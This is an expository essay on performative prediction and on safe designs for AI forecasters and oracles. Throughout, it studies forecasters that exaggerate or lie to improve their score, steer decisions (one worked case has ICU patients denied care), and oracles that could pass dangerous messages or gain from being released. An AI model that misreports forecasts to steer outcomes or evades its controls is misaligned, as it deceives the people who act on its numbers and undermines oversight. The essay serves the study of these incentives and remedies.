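Suppose the petrol service publishes 0.50 for a long stretch. Shortages occur in 64% of weeks, so the service retrains its model and publishes 0.64. Drivers react to the new forecast, shortages occur in 68.2% of weeks, and the service retrains again and publishes 0.682. The next two rounds give 0.6946 and 0.6984. Each round removes 70% of the remaining distance to 0.70, so the forecast approaches the value at which it matches how often shortages occur.

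Machine learning researchers were slow to study this process. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner observe that the economic work begun by Grunberg and Modigliani had no effect on the field, whose standard theory assumes that a model cannot change the data. They credit an earlier paper, also called *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), with founding the study of models that do. *Performative Prediction* calls a model *performatively stable* if no other model would have a lower error on the data that this model produces. It calls a model *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower error when each is scored on the data it would itself produce. A probability forecast scored with a strictly proper rule is stable exactly when it is honest. The petrol service's forecast is stable at 0.70 and optimal at 0.85.

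One of the paper's examples uses the same numbers. An outcome is more likely than not in one group and less likely than not in the other, and each prediction pulls the chance towards itself. The base chances are 14 points above and below one half, and the strength of the pull is 0.3. The stable model predicts 0.70 for one group and 0.30 for the other. The optimal model predicts 0.85 and 0.15, which lowers its error by pushing the two groups' chances further apart.

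Retraining doesn't always settle. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a single stable model under three conditions:

- **The loss curves upward everywhere.** The loss is the error that training minimises, and its curvature must be at least some amount *γ* in every direction.
- **The loss changes smoothly.** A small change in the data or the model changes its slope by at most *β* times as much.
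- **The influence is weak.** A small change in the model shifts the data by at most *ε* times as much, and *ε* is less than *γ*/*β*.

Each retraining then multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most *εβ*/*γ*. For a single probability under the Brier score, *γ* and *β* are equal, so the condition is that the slope of *f* stays below 1. In the petrol example the factor is 0.3.

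If any one of the conditions fails, retraining may never converge. In one example, where the loss is a straight line instead of a curve, the model jumps between −1 and 1 forever, however weak its influence. In a version of the Covid example, the forecasts alternate between 1 and 0. A forecast that infections are certain prevents them. The next model is trained on data with no infections, so it forecasts zero, and the infections return.

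Perdomo and colleagues prefer the optimal model, and value retraining partly because it gets close to an optimal model when the forecast's influence is weak. Oesterheld and colleagues prefer the stable one, because an optimal forecaster misreports and manipulates. They disagree about what the prediction is for. A retailer that loses money whenever its stock forecast misses may not mind if the forecast also makes demand steadier, but a reader who has to act on a probability needs it to be right. For a system meant to report, the second view seems better. It has the awkward implication that a developer can make a forecaster less honest by lowering its average error.

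The same choice arises in defining *regret*, the amount by which a learner's score falls short of the best alternative. If the alternative forecasts are scored on the outcomes that the learner's own forecasts produced, reporting 0.70 leaves no regret, since 0.70 is the best forecast of an event that happens 70% of the time. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, average regret of this kind goes to zero only if the average error does. But if each alternative is scored on the outcomes that it would itself have produced, the honest petrol forecaster has a regret of 0.009 a week, and a learner that minimises regret moves to 0.85.

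The requirement that influence be weak and smooth is hard to meet in practice. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) points out that it fails whenever people act on a threshold, as when physicians treat every patient whose predicted risk exceeds a fixed level. A patient just above that level then has a quite different outlook from one just below it. If the influence is smooth but strong, a stable model exists, but other researchers have proved that finding one can be *PPAD-hard*, meaning at least as hard as the hardest problems in a class for which nobody knows an efficient method.

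One way around this is to publish a model drawn at random from a mixture. The mixture is stable if no single model would have done better on the pooled data it produces. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that the models any low-regret learner passes through form a stable mixture, whatever the response function. Farina and Perdomo reduce the number of models a developer must deploy to find a stable mixture. For a model with *d* parameters and a tolerance of *ε*, their method needs roughly *d* × log(1/*ε*) deployments, while the number for earlier methods grew as a power of 1/*ε*. They count deployments because these are often the bottleneck. A large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. The count still grows with the number of parameters, and the proof requires a convex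 loss, so the method suits a small credit model much better than a large neural network.

Stability in this sense is also a weaker requirement than honesty. In the Covid example, a forecaster could publish 0.51 half the time and 0.49 the rest. Infections would then soar about half the time, and no constant forecast would do noticeably better on the pooled record. But each forecast would be as wrong as before, since publishing 0.51 always prevents the outbreak and publishing 0.49 never does. Anyone who knew this rule, including the forecaster, could predict every outcome perfectly.

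### Changing how the forecaster is paid

If a developer has to use a forecaster that maximises its score, or can't be sure that a learner will keep ignoring its own influence, they can try to remove the reward for influencing outcomes.

**Audits.** Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds a fine for misreporting. The expected fine grows with the squared distance between the report and the true chance. In the petrol example, let it be *s*/2 times the squared distance from 0.70. The best report is then

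0.70 + 0.12/(*s* + 0.8).

With no fine this is 0.85, with *s* = 2 it is 0.743, and with *s* = 10 it is 0.711. No finite fine brings it to 0.70, because near the honest report the fine for a small exaggeration is again negligible next to the gain. Chan solves this by dropping the scoring rule, paying the forecaster a flat fee and keeping the audit. The report then affects only the fine, which is smallest when the report is honest.

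The obvious drawback is that the auditor needs to know the true chance well enough to catch larger lies more often than smaller ones. An auditor who knew it exactly would not need the forecaster. Chan also doubts that one can fine an algorithm. For a system in training, this seems easier to solve than knowing when to impose the fine, since the developer can subtract a number from the system's reward.

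Another problem is that Chan takes the "true chance" to be the chance before the forecast has any effect. This makes no difference in the petrol example, where the prior chance is 0.70. It matters in Chan's other model, where a confident forecast makes the result closer, for example because a candidate's supporters stay at home when victory looks certain. If the candidate's chance is 0.90 beforehand, publishing a forecast of 0.90 lowers it to about 0.64. The fixed point, the forecast that would still be right after publication, is about 0.78. Under the audit, a forecaster would be fined for honestly reporting 0.78 and rewarded for reporting 0.90, which is about 26 percentage points too high as soon as voters read it.

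**Scoring the gap alone.** Of the two parts of the Brier penalty, only the uncertainty rewards manipulation. Boeken and colleagues therefore propose to estimate the squared gap from several outcomes of the same forecast and score that. If the event happens in a share *m* of *n* cases, their estimate for a forecast *p* is

(*m* − *p*)² − *m*(1 − *m*)/(*n* − 1).

The subtracted term corrects for chance variation in *m*, so the estimate is right on average. It works with as few as two cases, where it reduces to the product of the two errors, (*p* − *y*₁)(*p* − *y*₂). Suppose the petrol service publishes 0.70 in two similar weeks. The chance of two shortages is 0.49, with a penalty of 0.09. The chance of one is 0.42, with a penalty of −0.21, and the chance of none is 0.09, with a penalty of 0.49. Weighted by their chances, these penalties average zero. For a report of 0.85 the average is 0.011,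 which is the squared gap from the table, so the service no longer gains by exaggerating.

The estimate is noisy, which may well slow down training but doesn't affect which report is best on average. The need for repeated outcomes is a more important limitation. The method can work for a lender who gives the same score to fifty similar borrowers, but not for someone forecasting a particular election or bank failure.

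The paired cases also have to be alike. Suppose one week has a 60% chance of a shortage and another has an 80% chance, but the service publishes 0.70 for both. If the scorer pairs these weeks, the expected penalty is (0.70 − 0.60) × (0.70 − 0.80) = −0.01, which is lower than the zero that two accurate forecasts would get in properly matched pairs. Grouping cases by the forecast alone would therefore reward the service for failing to distinguish between the weeks. The scorer needs to group cases by facts that the forecaster doesn't control.

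**Prediction markets.** When many forecasters each have a small influence on the published forecast, none of them can gain much by moving it. Oesterheld and colleagues model a market in which the public forecast is a weighted average of the traders' reports, and each trader receives a proper score for its own report. In equilibrium, a trader's error is at most its weight times the bound on a lone forecaster's error. In the petrol market, ten equally weighted traders would each report about 0.709, and a hundred would each report 0.701.

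This protection works only if no trader is large. If one trader holds half the weight and the rest are tiny, the large one reports about 0.745 and the small ones 0.708. The published average is then 0.726, but the true chance is 0.708, as the small traders reported. The model also assumes that traders act independently and report only once. A hundred copies of one AI that had learned to act together would be a single trader with all the weight, and the forecast would return to 0.85.

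### Honest forecasts that do harm

None of these remedies protects the bank. Scoring the gap alone gives 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 the same expected penalty of zero, so a forecaster can publish 0.9, help cause the run and still get a perfect score. This is a reason to doubt that fixed points are the right target, though not a conclusive one.

The objection correctly identifies something honesty doesn't provide, but dishonesty doesn't provide it either. A forecaster rewarded by the ordinary Brier score would report that the run was certain. A reader who receives a fixed point can at least rely on the number when deciding what to do. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest using a forecaster that reports fixed points only where there is a single, desirable one. The developer would need to know a good deal about the response function to do this, and often doesn't.

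When several forecasts would each come true if published, the starting point determines which one retraining reaches, regardless of their scores. In the bank example, 0.6 is a tipping point because the slope of *f* there is 1.225, so retraining moves a nearby forecast further away. A service that starts at 0.50 moves to 0.476, then 0.446, and eventually reaches 0.1. One that starts at 0.70 moves to 0.718 and ends at 0.9. A developer who knew this could deliberately start low, although a week of bad news might later push the forecast above 0.6.

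A designer could also choose a scoring rule that favours one outcome. The exponential rule above rewards higher probabilities more, so it would favour the run, but its mirror image, *G*(*p*) = *e*^(*K*(1 − *p*)), favours 0.1 and keeps the report nearly honest. This amounts to giving the forecaster a stake in the bank's survival. That is harmless while the forecaster can influence events only through the published number, but a system that could also write reassuring articles would have a reason to write them. Boeken and colleagues go further and tie the score to the interests of whoever acts on the forecast, which in effect makes the forecaster an adviser (a later section discusses this case).

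Even a unique fixed point can be harmful. Suppose the chance of a petrol shortage would be 55% without a forecast. Publishing the honest forecast of 70% then causes 15 extra shortages in every hundred weeks, even though each forecast is accurate. No scoring rule can correct this, because the rule applies only after someone has decided to publish. The service would have to compare weeks with and without a forecast, and then perhaps stop publishing.

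## Asking questions whose answers the forecast cannot change

A developer can sometimes remove a forecaster's influence by changing the question, whereas a scoring rule leaves the influence in place and is meant to stop the forecaster from gaining by it. For example, drivers will react to any published forecast of a petrol shortage, but the question "how likely is a shortage if no forecast is published?" has the same true answer whatever the forecaster says.

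### One forecast for each policy

In the stylised Covid example, every overall forecast turns out wrong because officials use it to decide whether to impose social distancing. Boeken and colleagues instead ask for a *conditional forecast*, which gives the chance of many infections with distancing and the chance without it. Here the correct numbers are 0 and 1, respectively. The officials compare them and impose distancing, and infections stay low, as forecast for that policy. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change similarly projects global temperatures for several scenarios of air pollution, without predicting which one will happen.

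This works if the forecast affects infections only through the policy. Boeken and colleagues prove a general result for causal diagrams that contain the forecast, the condition (here the policy) and the outcome. A correct forecast is guaranteed to exist exactly when the condition blocks every path from the forecast to the outcome. If any path stays open, some mechanism that fits the diagram makes every forecast wrong, though a correct forecast may still exist in a particular case.

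The forecast can still affect infections, most obviously through private behaviour. People who read that infections will soar without distancing may choose to stay at home. Suppose that when the published chance of many infections without distancing is *q*, the true chance is 0.9 − 0.4*q*. A forecast of 0.9 then lowers the true chance to 0.54. A forecast of about 0.64 would be correct, because it is the fixed point where the forecast and the true chance match, but the forecaster again has an incentive to report a different number. In weeks without distancing, a forecaster paid by the Brier score does best by reporting 0.61, which makes the true chance 0.66.

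The forecaster can close this path by conditioning on private behaviour as well as policy, giving a number for each combination of policy and, say, how much people travel. Two policies and five levels of travel require ten forecasts, and any one week tests only one of them.

The forecast can also affect the answer in a less obvious way, when the officials know something that the forecaster doesn't. Suppose their hospital data look bad in half of all weeks. With distancing, infections soar in 40% of the bad weeks and 10% of the good ones. After an alarming forecast, the officials always impose distancing, so infections soar in 25% of the weeks with distancing. After a mild forecast, they impose it only if the hospital data look bad, so infections soar in 40% of the weeks with distancing. The correct probability of "many infections, given distancing" therefore depends on the forecast, even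 though the forecast affects only the policy. Including the hospital data in the condition would solve this, but only if the forecaster knew that the data mattered.

Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of no open path may be hard to justify in practice. They also mention a study of Covid forecasting in Germany and Poland that handled the problem differently, by predicting only over periods too short for new health measures to make much difference.

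When the assumption holds, learning is much easier. The petrol service needed several rounds of retraining to get close to its fixed point. If every policy sometimes occurs and the model is flexible enough, one round with ample data gives the correct conditional forecasts, and further retraining does not change them.

But most of the conditional forecasts are never tested. If officials always choose distancing, nobody finds out whether the number for no distancing was right, and a forecaster may misstate that number to steer the officials' choice (see the next section). Some readers also need an overall number. A hospital ordering beds has to weight each conditional forecast by the chance that officials choose that policy, and the forecasts influence that chance.

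### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, consider an *oracle*, an AI that can act only by answering questions. They make deliberately pessimistic assumptions: the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, and at least one of its possible answers would lead its users to release it, which would earn it the highest possible reward. Their *counterfactual oracle* works as follows:

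1. A user asks about something that an automatic system can measure later, such as a share price in three months' time.
2. The oracle answers, without knowing whether anyone will read the answer.
3. In most rounds, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero and then read the answer.
4. In a small random share of rounds, nobody reads the answer. The automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle by a proper scoring rule.

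The oracle is rewarded only in the hidden rounds, where its answer cannot affect the outcome. It therefore does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer.

The chance of an event when nobody reads the forecast can differ a good deal from the chance when people read it. Suppose again that the chance of a petrol shortage is 55% when no forecast appears. The oracle answers 55%, drivers react, and the chance rises to 65.5%. The answer is correct for a week without a forecast, but 10.5 percentage points too low for the week when people read it.

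Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the gap with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. A company's actual profit was 70% of what it would have been with no prediction, plus 60% of the published prediction. A company that would have earned 6 was therefore predicted to earn 6 and actually earned 7.8. The network's error fell to zero in the hidden rounds but not in the others. (The prediction that would have come true for this company is 10.5.)

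The gap is an advantage for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask an oracle about future risks want its predictions to prevent themselves from coming true. In the Covid example, the oracle would report that many infections are certain, because officials who see no forecast do nothing. Officials who read this report would impose distancing and prevent the outbreak.

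A low hiding rate leaves few rounds to score. At a rate of 1%, 10,000 rounds yield about 100 scored ones. A service that forecasts once a day gets three or four a year, and has about a one in forty chance of getting none. Even 100 scored rounds give only a rough measure of accuracy. If the forecast was 0.70 every time, the share that came true has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. A rate of 10% would yield ten times as many scored rounds, but users would lose about a tenth of the answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke also allow several questions per round, all hidden or shown together. Twenty questions a day would give the daily service about 73 scored answers a year, though they would come in only three or four batches.

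A low rate also means that even a small fault in the shutdown can outweigh the reward for accuracy. If the rate is 1% and the highest reward is 1, perfect accuracy earns at most 0.01 per round on average. An answer with a 2% chance of somehow securing the full reward after people read it would earn 0.99 × 0.02, or about twice as much.

The method also requires an outcome that someone can observe without reading the answer. If a user asks whether a medical treatment will work, doctors must still try the treatment in the hidden rounds, or there will be no outcome to score. The problem is worse for a request to design a new drug, because nobody will make the drug if nobody reads the design. An automated laboratory could make and test the drug without anyone reading the design, but then the answer would affect the world in the rounds that are scored.

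Users whose answer is withheld must not ask a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle's score would then depend on how people react to the second oracle's answer. The absence of an answer should also not influence what people do. If a petrol forecast normally appears every Monday, drivers will notice when it is missing, and the oracle will be predicting how they react to its absence.

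*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant that hides answers only in the world model the oracle uses for planning. Users still get every answer, but the result depends on how well that model represents a situation that never occurs. *Contest*, which offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, notes that with these designs in general, users can't ask whatever they like or hold long discussions to clarify terms, and the answer may concern a world they don't live in.

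### Limiting the oracle to a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, lets people read every answer and scores each one. The oracle cannot write a persuasive letter, for example, because it must choose from a list of answers that its designers consider safe, such as company names or just "yes" and "no".

The oracle can still influence the outcome through its choice of answer. Suppose the question is which company's share price will rise most this week, and the reward runs from 1 for naming the best performer to 0 for naming the worst. If the oracle stayed silent, company A would rise by 5%, company B by 3%, and the rest by less. If naming a company adds one percentage point to its rise, B can reach only 4%, so the oracle does best by naming A. If naming adds four points, B reaches 7% and overtakes A. The oracle then gets the full reward for naming either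 company, and its answer helps decide which company rises most.

Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer would be the same if the oracle said nothing. To recognise such a question, a designer has to know roughly how strong the oracle's influence is. The short list limits the harm from a badly chosen question, but the best answer can still depend on what the oracle says.

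Longer answers can bring back the danger that the list was meant to remove. Suppose the designers trust messages of up to 5 bits, which allow 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. This is safe if they can score the first half before running the second oracle. If they can score only the whole answer, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message, and both gain when someone reads it. An oracle's reward must also depend only on its current answer, since otherwise it could spread such a message over several rounds.

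### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, wants to train a predictor that has no preference about what happens. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, compares it to the laws of physics, which give predictions without favouring any outcome. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out the latest full version of this proposal, called Scientist AI. It has four parts:

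- **Labelled data.** The training data separate facts from claims. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a company's statement that its product is safe is evidence that the company made the statement, and whether the product is safe remains an open question.
- **A fixed target.** The predictor learns to approximate the *Bayesian posterior*, meaning the probabilities that follow from its starting assumptions and a fixed set of data.
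- **Consequence-invariant training.** Nothing in the training may reward or select a model for what happens after its answers go out. This forbids a habit that many developers would consider prudent, namely keeping whichever version made the smallest errors in use. Results from deployment may enter the data for a later model.
- **Decisions outside the predictor.** Separate code, the *scaffold*, decides which answers to release, using explicit criteria that people can audit.

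A predictor that ignored its own influence would often be wrong when people listened to it. Bengio and colleagues therefore train their predictor to answer questions about the effect of releasing a given number. For example, if the service publishes a 0.50 probability of a petrol shortage, the actual probability is 0.64. If it publishes 0.70, the actual probability is also 0.70, so the scaffold can publish that number. Because each question specifies the number published, the right answer doesn't depend on which number the service eventually publishes.

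In the bank example, the scaffold would find three forecasts that would come true if published: 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. It could choose 0.1 because that makes a run least likely. In the Covid example, no forecast would come true, and Bengio and colleagues suggest publishing one that comes close. Taken literally, that means publishing 0.5, which is too low to trigger distancing, so infections rise sharply. Publishing 0.51 would be about equally wrong but would prevent the outbreak. Somebody has to choose between the two, and the proposal's advantage is that the choice is visible in the scaffold's code.

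### What training on the past leaves open

Even if the developer follows all these rules, the training data may not determine how the predictor behaves once its answers can affect the outcome. Suppose two models are trained on events that no forecast could affect. One reports the chance of the event, and the other reports whatever number has the best expected Brier score, taking its own influence into account. These numbers are the same when the forecast has no influence, so the two models give identical answers throughout training. When they later forecast the petrol shortage, which their answers can affect, the first reports 0.70 and the second reports 0.85.

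This is the generalisation route to steering that Hudson lists. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* concludes that a predictor blind to its own effects would be ideal for safety, but that it is unlikely to arise by default and nobody knows how to train for it. The counterfactual oracle has the same gap, because its answers have no influence in any of the rounds that train it. The paper considers such oracles safer only to the extent that this setup makes them blind to their own effects.

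Bengio and colleagues have several replies. One is to add examples of influence to the data by setting up small artificial cases in which a prediction affects the result and recording what happens. The two models would then disagree on some of the data. That would help, although a model could learn to answer correctly in the artificial cases and still behave differently elsewhere.

Another reply is that consequence-invariant training gives a model no advantage for steering. Bengio and colleagues define this formally as a symmetry, in which swapping two futures that are equally likely given the past makes no difference to the training. They illustrate what such a symmetry rules out in a predictor with a number that moves up or down by one at each step. If the predictor forecasts a chance of an upward move between 25% and 75%, that becomes the actual chance. A predictor that steers could bring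 the number to 10 by forecasting that it will probably rise when it is below 10 and probably fall when it is above. A predictor that treats positive and negative positions as mirror images cannot do this, but it could still hold the number near zero, which is its own mirror image. They acknowledge that the training requirement is hard to check from a model's answers.

Their main theorem addresses models that become dangerous by accident. It states that

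chance that training produces a dangerous model ≤ *C* × *R*.

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous models among randomly initialised models with similar training error, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. They argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. Suppose a chatbot could harm 100 users only if the predictor wrongly approved 100 messages to each. If each error occurred in one model in a hundred, independently of the others, the share of models making all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

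Bengio and colleagues say that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. But the figure is so small because it assumes independence, and the steering model above doesn't need 10,000 separate coincidences, because a single rule, "give the answer with the best expected score", produces all its errors. They reply that such a model would still have to produce a rare pattern of errors, and that it would either reveal its aims in its explanations or be penalized in training for the inconsistencies. That may be right, but they cannot calculate *C* or *R*. Experiments could show that *R* is too large, but not that it is small enough.

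The theorem also doesn't cover a single, slightly dishonest forecast, such as 0.85 instead of 0.70, because it applies only to harms that require many errors or very large ones. Expecting a single forecast to be honest relies on a separate argument that the predictor approaches the Bayesian posterior with enough data and computing power, and nobody knows how much is enough. Bengio and colleagues give requirements for labelling the data but no finished method, and they want to train the predictor from scratch. As a cheaper first test, they suggest retraining an existing language model on labelled data and checking whether it becomes safer and more accurate.

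## Rewarding forecasters whose answers decide what is done

A conditional forecast can influence which option is chosen, and therefore which forecast is tested, even though it cannot change what would happen under each option. Suppose a manager has to hire one of two developers and asks an AI how likely each is to finish a project on time. The true chances are 0.5 for developer A and 0.25 for developer B. The manager hires the developer with the higher forecast, then uses the logarithmic rule to score the AI's forecast for that developer.

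If the AI is honest, the manager hires A, and the AI's expected score is

0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5 = −0.693.

If it reports 0.2 for A and 0.25 for B, the manager hires B, and the expected score is

0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.562.

The forecaster scores better by lying because B will probably fail, which is easier to predict than A's even chance. According to Hudson, these numbers come from Othman and Sandholm (2010), who introduced the problem. Lying also scores better under the Brier score, where Boeken and colleagues calculate −0.25 for the honest forecaster and about −0.19 for the liar.

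Checking the AI's forecasts against results would not expose the false forecast for A, because the manager never hires A and so nobody tests it. Developers like B do finish on time in a quarter of cases, as the AI forecast.

Under either rule, the AI prefers the option whose chance of success is further from 0.5. If A's chance were 0.9 and B's 0.6, the AI and the manager would both prefer A. But if every option is more likely to fail than succeed, the AI always prefers the one most likely to fail.

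In a grimmer example from Hudson, a type of intensive-care patient has a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. If the predictor reports both chances honestly, the hospital gives the care and the predictor's expected Brier penalty is 0.16. If it instead claims that more than 90% would die even with the care, the hospital withholds the care, the expected penalty falls to 0.09, and 70 more patients in every hundred die.

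Othman and Sandholm considered a single forecaster advising a decision maker who always takes the action with the best forecast. They proved that no *symmetric* scoring rule, meaning one that treats success and failure alike, can guarantee both that the decision maker takes the best action and that the forecaster does strictly best by describing that action honestly.

In the hiring example, the liar still tells the truth about B. Boeken and colleagues show that a forecaster can be rewarded for lying even about the action taken if the designer doesn't know how people will react to the forecasts. For example, a decision maker might pick the less predictable action whenever the forecasts are close to correct, and the forecaster would then score better by also giving a false forecast for the action taken. Their method of scoring only the gap between forecast and frequency removes the reward for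 predictable actions, but it gives the honest AI and the liar in the hiring example the same perfect score.

### Choosing at random

The manager can make every forecast matter by sometimes hiring the developer with the lower forecast. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011) divide the forecaster's score by the probability that the decision maker would choose the action they took.

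Suppose the manager hires the favourite with probability 0.9 and the other developer with probability 0.1. The forecast for the favourite is scored nine times as often as the other forecast, but each of its scores gets a ninth of the weight. The AI's expected total is therefore the sum of its expected scores for both developers, −0.693 − 0.562 = −1.255, whichever of them is the favourite. Reporting 0.2 for A lowers A's part of the sum to −0.916 and leaves B's unchanged, so the lie now reduces the expected total by 0.223.

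The decision maker must give every action some chance of being taken. Otherwise, two forecasters who disagree only about an action that nobody will take would expect the same score from any given report, and no scoring rule could make each of them strictly prefer to report its own belief.

In this example the manager's chance of a punctual project falls from 0.5 to 0.475. A smaller probability of hiring the other developer would reduce that loss, but the rare scores would have to be multiplied by more, and at one in a thousand they would be multiplied by a thousand. Chen and colleagues prove that the most the decision maker might have to pay grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. When the forecaster is an AI in training, the AI's developer needs more data, because it has to wait for rare actions to occur.

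The manager also has to keep a promise to hire the worse candidate now and then, which Chen and colleagues call "simply not credible behavior". A hospital using this method would have to withhold useful care at random. The method is much better suited to software that makes thousands of small, harmless choices a day. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) simulate a setting like this in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*. Several learning agents, each with part of the relevant information, make forecasts for a repeated choice whose best option depends on the circumstances, and rules of this type score their forecasts.

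### Paying for good results

The manager could also drop the symmetry and pay more when the project succeeds. *Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2020) shows that, apart from some edge cases, every rule that makes a single expert recommend the best action amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the result.

For instance, the manager might sell shares that each pay $1 if the project finishes on time. The price starts at zero and rises by a cent with each share sold. If the AI recommends A, it buys until the price reaches 50 cents, which is what a share is worth to it. Its 50 shares cost about $12.50 and pay $25 on average. If it recommends B, it stops at 25 shares, which cost about $3 and pay $6.25 on average. It therefore recommends A, and the number of shares it buys shows that it believes A's chance is 0.5.

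Up to a constant factor, this is the same rule that Damani and colleagues use to train models to state their confidence.

When there are more than two possible outcomes, such a rule can reward an honest recommendation and an honest statement of the expected result, but not honesty about the rest of the forecast. Suppose project A will earn $20,000, $40,000, $60,000 or $80,000 with equal chances, and project B will certainly earn $40,000. A earns $10,000 more on average. But if the manager also pays the expert for getting the chance of each amount right, the expert has a reason to recommend B, because it can predict B's result perfectly.

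Boeken and colleagues avoid this problem by rewarding the expert with the decision maker's utility plus an ordinary proper score for accuracy, weighted by less than the smallest difference in expected utility between any two actions. If $100,000 counts as a utility of 1 and the accuracy score runs from 0 to 1, an honest forecast in the example has an expected accuracy score of 0.625 for A and 1 for B. At full weight, the expert's expected reward is higher for B (1.4) than for A (1.125). The two actions differ in expected utility by 0.1, so a weight of 0.09 is low enough, and the expected reward is then about 0.56 for A and 0.49 for B. The expert now has a strict incentive to report all of A's chances honestly.

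This doesn't contradict Oesterheld and Conitzer's result, which covers experts who might hold any belief, including that two actions are almost equally good. Here, the decision maker has to know in advance that no two actions are that close. Boeken and colleagues suggest that this assumption might be reasonable for a single high-risk, high-reward choice, such as whether to operate.

More restrictions apply when several experts advise on one decision. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that in general none of them may profit from the project's failure, so nobody can bet against it. The decision maker also cannot pay experts according to how much they changed the plan, the way a prediction market pays traders for moving the price towards the truth. The decision maker may still have to pay an expert whose information turns out to be useless.

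The biggest drawback is that someone has to define and measure what the decision maker wants. Hudson objects that this is often difficult, and that an outcome might change the decision maker's wishes or their ability to report them. A forecaster with shares in a project also has an incentive to influence the project, or the record of its success, by any available means besides its forecasts.

Sometimes the principal can have one expert recommend an action and another forecast its outcome. In one of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, the first expert may know the best action. If it makes a recommendation, the principal always follows it and pays that expert in proportion to the resulting utility. The second expert forecasts what the recommended action will lead to, and the principal pays it by the Brier score. This is safe because the forecast can't alter the decision. But if the forecaster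 knows something that should alter the decision, the principal must either ignore that information or bring back the original conflict.

### Making forecasters compete

Hudson's method keeps the symmetric score and the deterministic choice, and adds a second forecaster. It has two parts. The scoring is *zero-sum*, meaning that the forecasters' scores always add up to zero:

score of forecaster *i* = *s*(*p*ᵢ, *y*) − average of *s*(*p*ⱼ, *y*) over the other forecasters.

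Here *s* is an ordinary strictly proper score, *p*ᵢ is forecaster *i*'s forecast for the action taken, and *y* is the outcome. The other part is a rule for choosing an action when forecasters disagree. The decision maker judges each action only by its most favourable forecast, then takes the action whose forecast is best.

Suppose the manager asks a second AI, which has the same information and reports it honestly. The first AI's expected scores are then:

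| First AI's report for A and B | Developer hired | First AI's own score | Rival's own score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.25 | A | −0.693 | −0.693 | 0 |
| 0.2 and 0.25 | A | −0.916 | −0.693 | −0.223 |
| 0.5 and 0.6 | B | −0.815 | −0.562 | −0.253 |

Lying about A no longer works, because the manager acts on the rival's 0.5 for A. The first AI can still get B the job by overpraising B, but it then loses to a rival that described B correctly. B is easier to predict, but that raises both AIs' scores equally, so neither gains an advantage.

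An honest rival can't simply be assumed, so the proof has to rule out two liars. Hudson looks for an *equilibrium*, a set of reports from which no forecaster can gain by changing only its own. With two forecasters, either can guarantee a score of zero by copying the other. Since the scores add up to zero, both must expect exactly zero in equilibrium. It is then enough to show that whenever the manager would make the wrong choice, one of them could earn more than zero:

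- **Both underrate A.** Suppose both report 0.2 for A and 0.25 for B. Either could switch to 0.5 for A. The manager would then hire A, and the one that switched would win by 0.223.
- **Someone overrates B.** Suppose both report 0.6 for B. Either could switch to 0.25. The manager would still hire B because of the other's 0.6, and the one that switched would win by 0.253.

So in every equilibrium, the manager hires A and both forecasters describe A honestly. Hudson also proves that, among symmetric rules, only zero-sum rules of this form can achieve this whatever the decision maker's preferences. A developer is therefore unlikely to get the right incentive by accident.

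Acting only on the most favourable forecast may seem reckless, and Hudson acknowledges that a decision maker may not want to throw away half the information. Averaging the forecasts instead works with two forecasters if the decision maker's preferences meet a standard consistency condition. With more than two, the group can settle on false forecasts that no single forecaster gains by correcting. Suppose ten forecasters all report 0.1 for A and 0.25 for B. If one of them told the truth about A by switching to 1 for A and 0 for B, the averages would still favour B, by 0.225 to 0.19. The decision maker can avoid this by picking one forecaster at random and acting on its forecasts.

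The forecasts for actions not taken are less reliable, because a forecaster gains nothing from getting them right. A forecaster can still lose by making a large error. If one AI reports 1% for B, its rival could report 51%, cause the manager to hire B, and win by about 0.46 despite its own exaggeration. In this example, the rival can win this way only if the first AI's report for B is below about 8%. A decision maker who needs honest forecasts for more actions can choose at random among the acceptable ones. Disastrous actions can keep a probability of zero, which Chen and colleagues' method does not allow.

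The manager should also describe the actions in enough detail to cover the choices the forecasts could influence. If a diner asks only which restaurant to visit, the forecasts may still influence what they order. A long list of detailed actions need not be a problem, since the manager can compare one half of the list with the other, keep the better half, and repeat. A list of 1,024 actions takes ten comparisons.

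### A test with eight actions

Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly initialised neural network supplied the true probabilities. A simulated decision maker with random preferences usually took the action that looked best given the forecasts. Hudson deliberately rewarded steering during training, by including each forecast's effect on the decision maker's choice when calculating how to adjust the model.

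Without competition, the model became the most accurate of all on the actions the decision maker took. Its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the decision maker's utility levelled off early. A developer who checked only the forecasts for actions that were taken would have picked this model. Steering also reinforced itself, because the worse the model's forecast for an action was, the more it gained by discouraging that action and the less it gained by correcting the forecast.

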